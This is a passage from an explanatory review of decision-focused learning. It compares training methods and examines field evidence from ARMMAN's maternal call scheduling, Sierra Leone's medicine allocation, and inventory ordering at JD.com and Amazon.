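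LAVA was about 31 times faster than SPO+ on the first two problems, with only slightly higher regret, but 1.4 times faster on the shortest-path problem. In network problems such as this, more constraints meet at a corner than are needed to define it, so the same corner has many algebraic descriptions. The program may have to work through many of them to find all the neighbouring corners. Berden and colleagues therefore don't recommend LAVA for network problems, which usually have fast specialised solvers.

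Noise is a more serious weakness. The costs in the random linear programs and the shortest-path test had no noise, so the best plan in hindsight was also the best plan given the features. With noisy costs, the best plan in hindsight partly reflects luck, and LAVA doesn't account for how much better that plan was than the alternatives. Eilles-Chan Way and colleagues tested LAVA on their knapsack with ten limits, 100 items and up to 50% noise in the item values. Its regret was 4.5%, compared with 3.0% for SPO+, and it took over an hour, about as long as SPO+. Wan and Liu also found it weak on small, noisy datasets. With 200 examples of the shortest-path problem at degree 8, its regret was 25.9%, higher than the 23.9% from accuracy training and about twice the 12.7% from SPO+.

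### Putting prices on the constraints

Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues use the multipliers on the constraints, also called dual variables, to account for limited resources. One of their tests, inspired by refugee resettlement, assigns people to locations with limited capacity. Suppose a person has a predicted score of 0.8 in a popular town and 0.6 in a quieter one, where the score might be the chance of finding work. If the multiplier is 0.3 for the popular town's capacity and zero for the quieter town's, subtracting it gives adjusted scores of 0.5 and 0.6, so the person goes to the quieter town.

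With the right prices, each person can take the option with the highest adjusted score, without anyone solving the whole assignment problem. To get a gradient, the method replaces this choice with shares that change smoothly. In this example, a typical setting gives the popular town a 27% share and the quieter one 73%. The dual-guided loss scores these shares using the true outcomes.

The prices depend on the forecasts, so they go out of date as training proceeds. The program can call the solver to recompute them every few passes, or only when the choices break a constraint. Recomputing them every 20 passes would take three rounds of 10,000 calls, or 50 minutes in total. Alternatively, the company could compute them once, from the true values, in 17 minutes.

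In tests with 10 or 50 people and three places, and on knapsacks with 24 or 48 items, the dual-guided loss reached low regret far sooner than SPO+. On the larger versions, differentiating through a smoothed optimiser eventually reached slightly lower regret, but took about 100 times as long. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues did not test stored solutions or LODL, which would have been closer to the dual-guided loss in speed.

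The method works only if the decision is to pick one option from each of several groups. This includes knapsack problems, where each item is a choice between "take" and "leave". The theoretical guarantee also requires that solving the problem without the whole-number rule still always gives whole numbers, which is true of many assignment problems but not of knapsacks. The basic loss tended to inflate the forecasts for attractive options when capacity was tight, so Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues adjusted it and added some squared error.

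### Rescaling the records

Wan and Liu's method, WISE, needs no solver calls at all, either before or during training. Because regret ignores the scale of the forecast but grows with the true costs, the forecaster only has to learn the direction of the cost vector, and days with higher costs should count for more. The loss is

WISE = ‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

where ‖c‖ is the length of the true cost vector. On the wet Monday, c = (30, 40) has a length of 50, so the forecaster's target is (0.6, 0.8) and the day has a weight of 50. Wan and Liu describe this as a change of probability measure, because it is equivalent to drawing expensive days more often and then shrinking every cost vector to length one. They show that doing only one of the two can lead to the wrong decision. With both, the ideal forecast is the average cost vector divided by the average length, which leads to the same decision as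 the average itself.

The difference from squared error is easiest to see on a day when all costs are ten times higher than usual. The same percentage mistake then counts 100 times as much in squared error, but only ten times as much in WISE and in regret. WISE should therefore help most when a few days have enormous costs, as in the shortest-path test at high degrees. These are Wan and Liu's results with 1,600 noisy examples:

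| Method | Regret, degree 1 | Regret, degree 4 | Regret, degree 8 | Training time, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.6% | 11 s |
| WISE | 15.6% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 13 s |
| LAVA | 16.7% | 8.1% | 11.5% | 49 s |
| SPO+ | 15.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 17 min |

At degree 8, WISE closed more than 60% of the gap between accuracy training and SPO+ while training about 80 times faster than SPO+. It did less well on a small knapsack problem with 800 examples at degree 4, where its regret was 6.4%, compared with 6.5% for accuracy training and 5.7% for SPO+.

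Wan and Liu present WISE as decision-focused learning, but its loss doesn't account for which decisions are allowed, so it is closer to a two-stage method with better weights. A routing problem and a warehouse problem with the same cost data would get the same forecaster, even if an error that is harmless in one leads to a bad decision in the other. WISE takes only a line or two of code, so it is also a useful baseline, and a slower method that can't beat it is probably not worth running.

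### Decision time and software

These differences affect only training. Each new decision needs one forecast and one solver call under both approaches, although some forecasts make the problem harder to solve. In Zheng and colleagues' test with 200 stops, the solver took 1.2 seconds on average with least-squares forecasts and 1.7 seconds with SPO+ forecasts. Their learned solver can also replace the ordinary one for new decisions. It produced a route in about 14 milliseconds but raised regret from 14.1% to 21.1%.

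Two free libraries cover much of the standard work. PyEPO handles problems with unknown costs in a linear objective and known constraints, including problems with whole-number variables. The user writes the optimisation model and supplies the features and true costs. The library solves each past example and provides losses such as SPO+ and a function that measures regret. Berden and colleagues built their code on it, and Wan and Liu ran their experiments in it with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

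The other library, cvxpylayers, covers convex problems, including those with forecasts in the constraints, but not whole-number decisions. For linear programs, the user has to add the smoothing term described earlier.

With either library, a team still has to build the forecaster, collect the true costs of the options it did not choose, and decide how to tune the model on regret. If forecasts enter the constraints, the team must also define what happens when a plan turns out to be impossible. For their travel-budget problem, Zheng and colleagues specified that the traveller follows the planned order until the budget runs out and collects nothing from the remaining stops.

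## What happened when health programmes used decision-focused models?

Two health programmes reported better results in the field with decision-focused models than without them. An Indian charity used one to choose which mothers should get a phone call, and Sierra Leone's government used one to divide medicines among clinics. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from decision-focused training. The Indian trial compared the two training methods directly, but the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The Sierra Leone study measured the effect of a whole new system, of which the training loss was only one part.

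### Which mothers should get a call?

The charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, which sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers in India. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and around 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can encourage a mother or fix a practical problem, such as messages that arrive at a bad time of day. But in 2022 about 20,000 mothers joined each month and staff could make only 1,000 live calls a week, according to *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023).

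A system called SAHELI ("female friend" in Hindi) draws up the weekly call list. It went live in April 2022. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) say in *Decisions and Deployment* that it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI treats choosing whom to call as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a planner repeatedly chooses which of many options to act on. "Restless" means the options also change when the planner leaves them alone, just as a mother may stop or start listening whether or not anyone phones her.

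A mother counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model uses four probabilities for each mother's chance of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The aim is to have as many engaged weeks as possible over the long run, with later weeks counting for less.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers at once is intractable in general. SAHELI uses a shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, which gives each mother a priority score called the Whittle index. If the programme earned a reward for every week it didn't call a particular mother, a large enough reward would make it better not to call her. Her index is the reward at which calling and not calling are equally good, so it measures how much a call to her is worth. Each week the programme calls the mothers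 with the highest indexes.

Suppose Asha and Bina have both stopped listening, and each has a 10% chance of starting again next week without a call. A call would raise Asha's chance to 40% and Bina's to 30%, so a planner who looked only one week ahead would call Asha. But once Bina is engaged, she has a 90% chance of staying engaged from week to week, while Asha has only a 60% chance. If each week counts 10% less than the week before, and calls make no difference to mothers who are already listening, the total value of being engaged instead of not engaged is

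- Asha: 1 / (1 − 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.1)) = 1.82 engaged weeks
- Bina: 1 / (1 − 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1)) = 3.57 engaged weeks

The index multiplies this value by the increase in probability, then by 0.9 because the benefit starts a week later. That gives 0.49 for Asha and 0.64 for Bina, so the programme should call Bina first.

The first live version of SAHELI was a two-stage system. It sorted past mothers into 20 groups by their listening patterns and estimated the probabilities for each group. New mothers have no listening history, so the system assigned them to groups by features such as age, income and education. The project later adopted decision-focused learning to improve the system, according to *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024).

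### Training on old call records

Verma, Mate and colleagues, in *Case Study*, a 2022 workshop paper, describe how they trained one forecaster of each kind for a field trial. Both were neural networks of the same design, which took in a mother's features and predicted her four probabilities. Both learned from the records of 19,000 mothers over five weeks in early 2022. The two-stage network learned by making the recorded changes in engagement as probable as possible. The decision-focused network learned by repeating these steps:

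1. Predict the four probabilities for each mother.
2. Compute the Whittle indexes from them.
3. Turn the indexes into a rule for choosing whom to call.
4. Estimate how much engagement that rule would have produced among the mothers in the records.
5. Adjust the network to raise the estimate.

*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) uses a smooth version of the rule for choosing which mothers get a call during training, because a strict cut-off would give no useful gradient.

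Step 4 is harder than computing regret for the driver's two roads, because nobody knows how a mother would have behaved if the staff had made a different choice. Estimating the results of one rule from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation, and it often works by reweighting the records. For example, if the staff used to call mothers like Asha 10% of the time and the new rule would call them 30% of the time, each recorded call to such a mother counts three times. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* that these estimates are notoriously noisy. The noise is likely to be worst when the records contain few calls, as they did here.

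### The trial with 9,000 mothers

The trial divided 9,000 mothers into three groups of 3,000. The control group received only the automated messages. In each of the other two groups, health workers also made 300 live calls a week for six weeks. The two-stage network selected which mothers to call in one group, and the decision-focused network selected them in the other. The researchers then tracked all three groups for four more weeks.

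They measured success by counting engagement drops. A mother who was engaged at the start adds one drop for every later week in which she isn't engaged, and a mother who wasn't engaged at the start subtracts one for every week in which she is. The control group had 1,765 drops in total.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Drops prevented, compared with the control group | 181 | 560 |
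| As a share of the control group's drops | about 10% | about 31% |
| Drops prevented per mother, from a regression that also used her features | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| p-value, compared with the control group | 0.48 | 0.024 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The decision-focused group prevented 379 more drops than the two-stage (TS) group. The 2026 chapter says 560 more "compared to the TS group", but the percentages and the original trial report show that both groups' counts, including the 560, are relative to the control group.

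The design is a very good test of decision-focused training. The two treated groups had the same type of network, training records, scoring rule and number of calls. Only the training objective differed, and random assignment made the groups comparable.

The statistical evidence is weaker. The decision-focused group did significantly better than the control group and the two-stage group did not, but that doesn't establish a significant difference between the two methods. Verma and colleagues report no direct test of that difference in engagement drops, but their p-values allow a rough one. They imply a standard error of about 0.085 drops per mother for each comparison with the control group. The groups were equally large, so a comparison between the two methods should be about as uncertain. The gap of 0.13 drops per mother then has a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that chance would produce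 a gap this large in about one trial out of eight if the methods were equally good. On its website, ARMMAN says the study shows that decision-focused learning outperforms the two-stage method, which is more than these figures support.

Verma and colleagues directly compared how mothers' listening changed between the two weeks before a live call and the two weeks after it. After the call, mothers in the decision-focused group listened to an average of 17 more seconds of a message than before, compared with 7 more seconds in the two-stage group, a statistically significant difference. But the two networks selected different mothers. A mother who has listened unusually little for two weeks will tend to listen more in the next two even without a call, so a network that selected more such mothers would look better on this measure.

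The two-stage method also did much better in earlier studies. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a 2021 pilot with 23,003 mothers, in which two-stage call lists reduced engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044). The callers didn't know which group a mother belonged to. Calling mothers in order of enrolment reduced drops by only 5%, so choosing whom to call seemed to matter. The version of SAHELI that went live in 2022 reduced drops by 30.5% compared with a similar group who received no calls. Both two-stage results are about as good as the decision-focused result in the later trial. The studies differed in their mothers, dates and share of mothers called, so they can't show which method is better, but they suggest that the two-stage method's 10% may have been unusually low.

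### Why large trials can still be noisy

A 9,000-person trial of a rule for allocating calls is less informative than a drug trial of the same size. Mate and colleagues give two reasons. First, calls are limited, so whether a mother gets one depends on who else is in her group, which links the outcomes within the group. Second, many mothers would receive the same treatment under either rule, so variation in their listening adds noise to the comparison but no information about the rules.

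The first problem also casts doubt on the p-values, because standard tests assume that outcomes are independent. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) developed tests that allow for the dependence. They used these tests to reanalyse the trial and confirmed its earlier conclusions.

They also proposed a more precise comparison, which compares only the mothers a rule selected for calls with the mothers in the control group whom the same rule would have selected. In their experiments, this usually made the confidence intervals less than half as wide. They add that the trial had needed many calls because the older comparison is so imprecise. Six weeks of 300 calls can reach up to 60% of a group, compared with about 20% in the pilot. As more mothers get calls, the average benefit per call tends to fall, and a better ranking can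 make less difference.

### Less accurate overall, better at the top of the list

Verma and colleagues also checked the forecasts against probabilities estimated from the mothers' behaviour during the trial. They used those probabilities to work out which mothers should have been at the top of the list.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
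| Average error, mothers who should have been at the top of the list | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the list that belonged there | 22% | 41% |

This pattern is what we would expect if the argument for decision-focused learning is right. The decision-focused network was less accurate than the two-stage network for mothers overall but slightly more accurate for those who should have received a call, and it identified nearly twice as many of them. Its Whittle indexes also fell into two clusters, one high and one low, as if it had learned to sort mothers into "call" and "don't call", while the two-stage network's indexes formed a single cluster.

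One weakness of the comparison is that the list of mothers who should have been called is uncertain. Each mother's "true" probabilities came from a few weeks of her own behaviour, and many mothers received no call in that time. Verma and colleagues also note that the two-stage network was less accurate because the training records contained too few past calls. With more records of calls, it might have done as well as the decision-focused network.

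### Did the calls change health behaviour?

Listening to messages is only useful if it leads to better health. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) describes a later study in which researchers randomly assigned 34,453 mothers either to a group with decision-focused call lists or to a control group with no live calls. The system also drew up a list for the control group, but nobody phoned the mothers on it. Interviewers who didn't know which group a mother was in surveyed mothers from both lists about three months after their due dates. They tried to reach 3,024 mothers and completed 1,554 interviews.

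The 2026 chapter reports improvements on three questions, with answers scored from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.31 for still taking calcium pills (p = 0.041), from 0.23 to 0.28 for still taking iron pills (p = 0.098), and from 0.77 to 0.84 for knowing the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). The chapter describes all three as significant, though the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The survey also covered other topics, and with more questions it is more likely that some will show a difference by chance.

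These results are encouraging for the programme, but the control group received no live calls, so the study measures the benefit of the calls rather than of decision-focused training in particular. A call list from a two-stage model might have produced the same benefit.

### Sharing out medicines in Sierra Leone

Every three months, Sierra Leone's government divides a limited stock of essential medicines among more than a thousand health facilities. Some end up with too much while others run out. Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, set out to forecast demand at each facility and then choose the allocation that minimises expected unmet demand, the average of

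Σₙ max(demandₙ − allocationₙ, 0)

where n runs over the facilities and the total allocation can't exceed the stock.

The data ran from March 2019 to January 2022, which gave at most 34 months of training records for each medicine at each facility. On average, 40% of a facility's records were missing or unreliable. Separate models for each facility performed very poorly, so the researchers trained one random forest on all facilities and medicines together. This approach, called multi-task learning, lets a forecast for one facility use patterns from others.

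Adding decision-focused training was difficult at this scale. An earlier method that sends gradients through the optimiser completed only three passes through the data in several hours and performed very poorly. Another method, which changes how the trees in a forest split the data, hadn't finished after two days.

Their solution was to give each training record a weight that reflects how much an error there would affect the allocation. The weights come from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a chosen point by its value and slope at that point. Near a starting forecast, unmet demand is roughly

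constant + Σₙ wₙ × (forecastₙ − demandₙ)

The number wₙ is the rate at which unmet demand changes as the forecast for facility n rises. The chain rule gives wₙ by combining how the allocations change with that forecast and how unmet demand changes with the allocations.

Suppose clinics A and B both need supplies, while clinic C already has plenty and receives nothing. If the forecast for A rises by one pack, the optimiser moves half a pack from B to A. Suppose A actually ran short and B had packs to spare. The move then reduces unmet demand by half a pack, because B didn't need the half-pack it lost, so w is −½ for A. Raising the forecast for B does the opposite, so w is +½ for B. A small change in the forecast for C leaves its allocation at zero, so w is 0 for C. If A and B had both run short, their weights would also be zero, because moving packs between them would not change the total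 shortage.

Chung and colleagues then remove the signs and train on

Σₙ |wₙ| × |forecastₙ − demandₙ|

An error of 20 packs at clinic A now adds 10 to the loss, while an error of 100 packs at clinic C adds nothing. If the signs were kept, training could keep lowering the loss by raising the forecast for A indefinitely. But removing the signs discards information, because the loss now penalises a forecast for A that is too high as much as one that is too low.

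The result is an ordinary weighted error, which most forecasting software can handle. Chung and colleagues first train a forest on squared error, then run the optimiser once to compute the weights, and then retrain the forest with them. This takes far less computation than calling the optimiser throughout training, but the approximation is rougher because a slope describes a function well only near the point where it was measured.

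They tested the method on the last month of data, for eight medicines at 1,040 facilities. Both versions used a random forest and the same optimiser, and differed only in the training loss. The reweighted forest left less unmet demand for all eight medicines, and about a tenth as much for several of them. The improvement was smaller in a separate check on 20 facilities. Unmet demand fell from 18% to 13% at the ten that usually receive large allocations, and from 17% to 11% at the ten that receive small ones. Compared with the government's spreadsheet, which relied mainly on average demand over the previous three months, the new system cut average unmet demand from 15% to 1.3%. That reduction includes the benefit of a better forecaster and optimiser as well as the new loss.

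### What caused the 19% rise?

The government introduced a later version of the system in five districts, then extended it nationwide. According to the abstract of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026 and included in *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026), the system raised consumption of the allocated products by an estimated 19% in the districts that used it.

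The estimate comes from synthetic difference-in-differences. Ordinary difference-in-differences compares the change in the treated districts with the change in the untreated ones over the same period. The synthetic version first weights the untreated districts so that their combined trend before the rollout is similar to that of the treated districts. For example, if consumption rose from 100 to 125 in the treated districts and from 100 to 105 in the weighted comparison, the estimated effect would be 125/105 − 1, or 19%.

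This comparison removes the effect of events that hit the whole country equally, such as a national power cut. It can't remove the effect of a local event, such as an outbreak in one treated district, although the staggered start makes a single event less likely to explain the whole result. The national stock was also limited, so if extra medicine for the treated districts meant less for the others, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

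Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports a larger increase, 32%, at facilities serving poorer and more remote communities. The system now covers more than 70 products and costs $30 a month in server fees. Officials can override its recommendations, so the field result also depends on how they used the system.

The 19% is an estimate for the whole system, since it compares districts that had the new tool with districts that didn't. *Behind the Paper*, an account by one of the researchers, describes two other components that improved the forecasts: multi-task learning and "catalytic priors", which pull the forecast towards an estimate based on local population where records are poor. The team also built a web application that resembled the agency's old spreadsheets and trained staff to use it. Any of these changes could have raised consumption even if the forecasting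 model had been trained to minimise squared error.

Only the offline test separates the effect of the decision-aware loss from the effects of the other changes, and it covers one month of records and an earlier version of the system. To measure that effect in the field, some districts would have had to use the same tool with a forecaster trained only for accuracy.

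## Should the model skip the forecast and output the decision itself?

The model probably shouldn't skip the forecast entirely. Models that turn past data straight into an order have reduced stock at two very large retailers, JD.com in China and Amazon. But researchers at both companies have since put back some of the forecasts and ordering rules that the first models left out. In a 2026 study of perishable goods, a network without such rules usually did worse than a two-stage method.

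Both health programmes kept a forecast and used it to work out a plan. A direct decision model, like the one that goes straight from rain and Monday to "ring road", outputs the decision without a forecast. Retailers have used such models at scale for restocking, where the two-stage method has an unusual difficulty. A retailer reorders on fixed days, deliveries arrive after uncertain delays, and stock left over from one order reduces the need for the next. Even with a perfect forecast of how demand and delivery times can vary, finding the best sequence of orders is intractable, so a two-stage method has to simplify the problem before optimising.

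### Copying the best order in hindsight

*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem at JD.com by calculating the best order in hindsight, which is easy once the company knows the demand and the delivery dates.

Suppose a shop pays 1 a day for each unit in stock and 9 a day for each unit it is short. A delivery arrives when 20 units are left, the next one comes 15 days later, and customers buy 10 units a day. The best order covers the first 14 days, so it is 140 − 20 = 120 units. To cover the last day as well, the shop would have to store each extra unit for 14 days, at a cost of 14, to avoid a shortage that costs 9. If the deliveries are n days apart, a unit of stock costs h a day and a unit of shortage costs b, the order should cover the first

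⌊nb/(b + h)⌋ + 1 days

where the brackets mean rounding down. An order of this size leaves nothing over when the next delivery arrives, which is why the formula can treat each order separately.

Qi and colleagues calculate this order for every past ordering date and train a neural network to predict it from what JD.com knew at the time, including past sales, past delivery times and current stock. The network also outputs forecasts of demand and delivery time. These forecasts help train the network and can alert staff to a fault, but the network doesn't use the finished forecasts to set the order.

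This method's weakness is that the hindsight order depends on information nobody had at the time. In the newsvendor example, the best order in hindsight is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. A network trained to minimise squared error against these orders will order their average, 100, although the shop should order 150. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) object more generally that hindsight orders don't reflect how uncertainty should change the decision. A training loss that penalises small orders more than large ones could correct this. In JD.com's offline test, at least, the network did not order too little. It had higher storage costs and lower shortage costs than the hindsight orders.

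That test covered 24,333 food products, with 30 days of records for training and 30 for testing.

| Method | Average cost per product | Excess over best orders in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Best orders in hindsight | 3,059 | 0% |
| Direct neural network | 3,767 | 23.1% |
| Direct model built from decision trees | 3,977 | 30.0% |
| Two-stage, forecasting demand for each day | 4,157 | 35.9% |
| Two-stage, forecasting total demand between deliveries | 4,207 | 37.5% |
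| Textbook rule, gamma-distributed demand | 4,476 | 46.3% |
| Textbook rule, normally distributed demand | 4,532 | 48.2% |

The direct network's decisions cost 9% less than those of the better two-stage method. The comparison is reasonably fair, because both two-stage methods forecast with the same kinds of network, and Qi and colleagues reported each one at the demand quantile that gave it the lowest cost. But both two-stage methods treated the predicted delivery date as certain, and one that allowed for late deliveries might have narrowed the gap.

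JD.com then ran a field experiment for about a month in spring 2020, on tea sets and on baking and cooking ingredients. The network set the orders for 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse. Storage costs were 26.1% lower than in a control group of the same size, shortage costs were 51.7% lower and total costs were 40.4% lower. Products were out of stock on 17% of days, compared with 26% in the control group.

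The experiment was not randomised. Marketing and retail teams volunteered their products, and Qi and colleagues picked controls with similar demand and delivery times. Teams that volunteered may manage their stock more carefully than others. The control group used JD.com's existing two-step system, which combined machine-learning forecasts with an ordering rule and staff expertise. The 40% saving is more than four times the gap in the offline test, where the two-stage methods had the same network design. The products and cost settings differed, but some of the field saving probably came from replacing an older system rather than from skipping the forecast.

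### Practising on past demand

Madeka and colleagues avoid hindsight orders altogether. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it make decisions and scoring the results. Their model practises in a simulator that replays Amazon's past demand:

1. The network sees a product's stock, price, cost and sales history, and chooses an order.
2. The simulator adds any deliveries due that week and subtracts the demand that actually occurred.
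3. It records the revenue from sales minus the cost of the order, and moves on to the next week.
4. After many weeks, the program computes the gradient of the total profit back through the whole sequence and adjusts the network.

This works because a retailer's orders mostly don't affect how many people want a product, so any ordering policy can be tested on the same demand record. The gradient is also easier to obtain than in the driver's case, since even a slightly larger order changes the stock. Because the network trains on profit over many demand histories, it can learn to order extra when shortages are expensive.

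The sales record does need one correction, because a product that is out of stock has no sales even if people want it. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 1,000 visits led to 50 sales while the product was available, 400 visits while it was unavailable would add 20 units to the demand record.

They also prove that, given enough products, a replay of past demand reliably estimates a policy's profit. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of products and grows only linearly with the number of weeks, whereas in reinforcement learning generally, the data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that demand for different products is independent, an assumption that would not hold in a recession or around Christmas.

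In a simulated test on 19 later weeks, the network earned 79% as much as a policy with perfect foresight. A newsvendor policy, which orders up to a target based on forecast demand, earned 65%. But a simple rule that rescaled the newsvendor target using typical delivery times earned 74%, closing almost two thirds of the gap between the newsvendor policy and the network without reinforcement learning.

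Amazon's field test was better designed than JD.com's. Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between the new network and the newsvendor policy, its production system at the time, and ran the test for 26 weeks. The network reduced stock by 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in revenue. Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error for revenue, so the result doesn't rule out a small drop. The test also didn't include the rescaled rule, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

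### Putting forecasts and rules back

Amazon's researchers later found that such networks mostly learn the ordering rules known from theory, but don't follow them in every case. One rule is that a retailer with more stock should order less, but by no more than one unit for each extra unit in stock. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the network breaks rules like this.

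In their simulations, the penalty changed the average reward by at most 0.26%, because the original networks broke the rules mainly in situations that rarely arose. They argue that the rules still matter, since conditions can change after training and managers won't trust a system that orders more when the shelves are fuller. They also trained networks on half a year of sales from an Ecuadorian grocer that included no Christmas, then tested them on later years with several Christmases and an earthquake. They report that the penalty can make the networks more robust in new conditions. This test was also a simulation, so the 2022 experiment remains the better evidence for real warehouses.

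JD.com made a larger change when it needed to divide stock between regional warehouses and smaller ones near customers. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* that the hindsight method was impractical because the best decision for each warehouse depends on the stock in all the others. They add that the original network had performed poorly when demand fluctuated.

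The new model forecasts sales, uses the forecasts to set stock targets for each warehouse, and then simulates sharing out the available stock. Training minimises a mixture of simulated operating costs, forecast error and a penalty for falling below safety stock. If a warehouse runs out of umbrellas, staff can check whether the sales forecast was too low or the model set a poor target from a good forecast.

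In an offline test on two regions, the local warehouses met 58.59% of demand, compared with 57.55% and 57.12% under two methods that JD.com had used before. Lost sales across the region were slightly higher, at 2.86% compared with 2.81% and 2.78%. Both older methods started from demand forecasts, but one tested allocation policies in a simulator and the other solved a linear program. The test did not include the original end-to-end network, so it can't show how much the forecast step helped.

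The system now runs in all eight of JD.com's regions. Shen and colleagues report savings of about $6.1 million a year in stock-holding and capital costs at the local warehouses, and $22.3 million in transfer costs. These figures also include the effect of a new method for choosing which products to keep locally, and the paper describes no control group.

### Pretraining, then reinforcement

JD.com's next ordering model combines hindsight decisions with training in a simulator. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses each order as the number of days of demand it should cover. For every candidate number, a simulator replays past demand and records the resulting stock value and lost sales. An optimiser then picks a number for each product category to keep stock low without exceeding a limit on total lost sales.

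Zhao and colleagues train a network in three stages. It first learns to forecast sales, for which data are plentiful, and then to imitate the optimiser's choices. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for staying close to those choices and for finding orders that do better in the simulator. They adapted this stage from a method for fine-tuning language models, though their network has only about 0.93 million parameters.

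The field experiment ran for 30 days in September 2025 and covered 331 snack products in 3,899 product-warehouse combinations. Managers chose the products, favouring those whose automatic orders staff rarely overrode. Zhao and colleagues matched these with similar products that stayed on JD.com's existing system. The table shows the difference between the two groups, and how much of it remains after subtracting the difference between the same groups a year earlier.

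| Measure | Difference in September 2025 | After adjusting for the previous September |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to sell the stock | 5.27 days less | 4.07 days less |
| In-stock rate | 2.29% higher | 0.47% higher |
| Storage cost | 29.95% lower | About 18 percentage points less growth |

Most of the reduction in stock remains after the adjustment, but the improvement in availability nearly disappears. The adjusted figures are more credible, though other differences between the groups may have changed during the year-long gap.

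In an offline test on 5,319 snack products, the new model's total cost was 9.7% lower than that of JD.com's live system. But a textbook two-stage rule with gamma-distributed demand, using the same forecasting module, also beat the live system, by 7.0%. The new model's cost was only 2.9% lower than that rule's. The live system had to meet business targets that may explain some of its extra cost. Even so, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a company could get much of the new model's benefit by tuning its two-stage method.

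### A black box against inventory theory

In *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge*, Liao, Peng and Rong (2026) test whether building inventory theory into a network helps. They study products that spoil after a fixed number of days. They train on the total storage, spoilage and shortage costs that each order causes, rather than on the orders that would have been best in hindsight.

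The black-box network takes in the features and the stock, sorted by age, and outputs an order. The theory-guided network only learns how much stock the warehouse should have once the delivery arrives. A fixed calculation then subtracts the stock expected to be left by that time to get the order. For example, if the warehouse has 20 units, and 12 are expected to sell and 3 to spoil before the delivery, 5 will be left. If the target is 40, the order is 35.

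A third version multiplies the theory-guided orders by a constant chosen on the training data, which corrects a general tendency to order too much or too little. The two-stage benchmark forecasts demand and delivery times, fits normal distributions around the forecasts, and uses a rule that balances the costs of ordering too much and too little.

The real data came from a drinks company and included 60 days of training records for 853 product-warehouse combinations. In most settings the rescaled theory-guided network had the lowest costs, followed by the two-stage method and then the black box. When products lasted only four days, the two-stage method beat all three networks. That method's balancing rule is known to work relatively well for short shelf lives.

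Liao and colleagues also simulated 1,000 such combinations with 200 days of training data, which gave these average costs:

| Method | Independent demand, fixed delivery time | Demand correlated over time, fixed delivery time | Both vary | Both vary, with shared shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 9.32 | 15.99 | 19.48 | 23.61 |
| Black box | 8.93 | 16.32 | 20.24 | 24.89 |
| Theory-guided | 8.89 | 15.06 | 19.15 | 22.99 |
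| Theory-guided, rescaled | 8.81 | 14.83 | 18.54 | 22.23 |

The black box beat the two-stage method only in the simplest setting, while the theory-guided network beat it in all four settings, by about 2% to 6%. It is fairer to compare the version without rescaling, because the other methods' orders could have been rescaled too.

Liao and colleagues explain the result with the same trade-off between bias and noise that favours simple forecasters on small datasets. The black box can represent more ordering policies, including better ones. But it has to learn from limited data that old stock spoils and that existing stock reduces the need to order, facts that are built into the theory-guided network.

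### Direct decisions or decision-focused forecasts?

None of these field tests included a decision-focused forecaster, so a comparison has to rest mainly on how the methods work.

With decision-focused forecasting, an optimiser produces the final plan, so the plan obeys every constraint in the optimiser. A network that outputs decisions directly doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a warehouse has room for 100 units, and a network that handles one product at a time orders 60 units each of two products. Each order may be sensible by itself, but the warehouse can't hold all 120 units. Madeka and colleagues write down limits on space and capital but leave them to future work. Zhao and colleagues limit total lost sales when they compute the decisions for the network to imitate, but this doesn't force the network's own orders to respect the limit. A company can trim the orders afterwards, but then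 it is using decisions that the network never trained on. JD.com's allocation model is safer in this respect, because the network sets targets and a fixed rule divides the available stock.

A direct network also tends to need more data, since it has to learn relationships that an optimiser already contains. Amazon trained on two years of records for 80,000 products, and JD.com pooled tens of thousands of products to make up for a short history. A small shop can't gather that much data. A simulator helps by letting the network train on many stock levels that never occurred, but it can't supply new patterns of demand.

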